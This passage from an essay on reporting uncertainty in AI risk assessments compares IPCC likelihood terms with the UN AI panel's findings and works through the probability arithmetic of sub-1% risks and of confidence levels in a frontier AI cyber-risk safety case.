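The UN panel's section on economics shows a better way to report uncertainty. It cites a survey in which economists' median forecast was that US total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses labour and capital, would grow about 1.2% a year by 2030. If AI advanced rapidly, the median was 1.9–2.0%. Most of the disagreement was between experts considering the same scenario, so they disagreed more about how the economy would respond to AI than about how fast AI would improve. Saying only that AI will "likely" raise productivity would have left out the source of this disagreement.

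### When there is too little evidence for a probability

The UN panel lists the use of biological and chemical technologies by terrorists and other non-state groups among the subjects on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". According to the panel, studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents, but how much danger this creates remains poorly understood. Giving a precise percentage for that danger would overstate what is known.

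The IPCC's rules don't require a likelihood term, since authors can rate the evidence and agreement instead. A panel assessing AI risk could split its statement into two findings, one about the expertise needed and one about the size of the danger, and give the second a lower rating. For many AI risks, ratings of evidence and agreement would be more useful than likelihood terms.

They don't tell a minister whether to pay for a safeguard, though. To decide, she has to assume some probability, and if the experts won't offer one she will use her own. A wide range such as "0.1–10%, low confidence" may be more honest than a single figure and more useful than silence. If she would pay only when the risk is above 20%, that range settles the decision. If her threshold is 1%, she knows that better evidence could change her mind.

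AI assessments should include low-confidence findings in their summaries, although the IPCC tends to leave them out of its own. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may choose ineffective policies, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to harm. Including only well-supported findings in a summary encourages governments to wait, and they may never learn what worried the assessors.

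### Risks below 1%

The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0% to 1%. If an accident would cost more than 100 times as much as preventing it, prevention becomes worthwhile at a probability below 1%, so readers can't decide from this term alone whether to act.

Suppose a company deploys AI systems on 50 separate occasions, and each deployment could cause an accident costing $10 billion. "Exceptionally unlikely" describes the chance of an accident in every row of this table.

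| Chance of an accident per deployment | Most it is worth paying to prevent it, per deployment | Chance of at least one accident in 50 deployments |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 million | 39% |
| 0.1% | $10 million | 5% |
| 0.01% | $1 million | 0.5% |

The last column is calculated as if the deployments fail independently. Under that assumption, a regulator could approve 50 deployments one at a time, each "exceptionally unlikely" to cause an accident, and end up with a 39% chance of at least one accident.

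The 2024 proposal addressed this problem by suggesting numbers for extreme probabilities. That seems better than adding more terms that readers could confuse, and the IPCC's guidance already allows it. An assessment could report a probability as "less than 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000" without changing the scale.

Some people think the gravest AI risks are much larger than this. One Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). The company's rating of "low" applied to particular existing models, while the researcher was talking about AI in general, so the two statements don't necessarily conflict, though a reader might think they do. Defining "low" as a percentage wouldn't clear up the confusion unless both statements also specified the systems and the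 period they cover.

### What does 95% confidence in a safety case mean?

An author who puts a risk at 1 in 10,000 has to justify the number. One way to set out the reasoning is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied how to measure confidence in one. Their example has the top-level claim that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". They used a method called Assurance 2.0, which works roughly like this:

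1. The developer breaks the top-level claim into narrower claims until each one rests directly on evidence.
2. Reviewers check that the narrower claims, if true, would together prove the claim above them.
3. Critics inside and outside the company look for flaws. A claim with an unresolved flaw counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it.
4. Assessors give the claims at the bottom a probability, then combine these probabilities up to the top.

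Barrett and colleagues tried the last step on a small part of the case, the claim that the company could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. That claim depends on three narrower ones, which they gave made-up probabilities: monitoring detects the attack within a day (60%), staff update the safety case within five days (90%), and the company then shuts the system down within a day (80%). It also depends on four linking assumptions, one of which is that a successful drill shows what would happen in a real emergency.

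Multiplying all seven probabilities gives about 20%, if they are independent. A more cautious method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. Here the doubts add up to more than 100%, so the lower limit on the probability that the claim is true is zero. This doesn't show that the claim is false.

To reach 95% for this part of the case by multiplication, with the same probability *p* for all seven components, the company would need

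*p*⁷ = 0.95, or *p* ≈ 99.3%.

The cautious method gives almost the same answer. If every component had a probability of 95%, the product would be only 70%. A full safety case has many more components, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could be that confident in claims about future attacks.

They also propose getting the probabilities from a panel of language models, using a version of the Delphi method, in which experts usually revise their estimates after seeing one another's reasoning. They argue that this would be easier to reproduce than human judgement. But reproducible estimates can still be badly calibrated.

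Suppose a board reads that the company is 95% confident its system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Barrett and colleagues compare this figure to how far we can trust a forecast of sunshine from a forecaster who has been right 19 times out of 20. The company's figure measures how strongly the argument supports its claim. It does not mean there is a 5% chance of a serious cyberattack. If the claim is false, the risk is higher than the company considers acceptable, but the figure doesn't show how much higher.

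The forecaster's 95% comes from a record of past forecasts, but an AI developer has no long record of similar safety cases to check. The board also cannot safely compare figures from two companies, because each extra claim lowers the total, so a more thorough case can score worse. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the result to compensate, but that adds another subjective judgement.

The calculation is more useful for finding the weakest part of an argument. Raising the monitoring claim from 60% to 90% would lift the total from 20% to 30%, while raising the shutdown claim from 80% to 90% would add only two or three percentage points. If the two improvements cost about the same, the board could reasonably ask for better monitoring first.

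A developer can also put a probability inside the claim. Suppose it is 95% confident that the chance of a cyberattack causing more than $1 billion of harm is at most 0.1% a year. As in the ocean current example, the board has to allow for the argument being wrong, so it can be sure only that the overall chance is no higher than

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.1%.

That is about 50 times the figure in the claim. If the developer could show that the chance would be at most 2% even if its main argument failed, the limit would fall to about 0.2%. The board therefore needs to know how large the risk could be if the argument is wrong, which it can't learn from the 95%.
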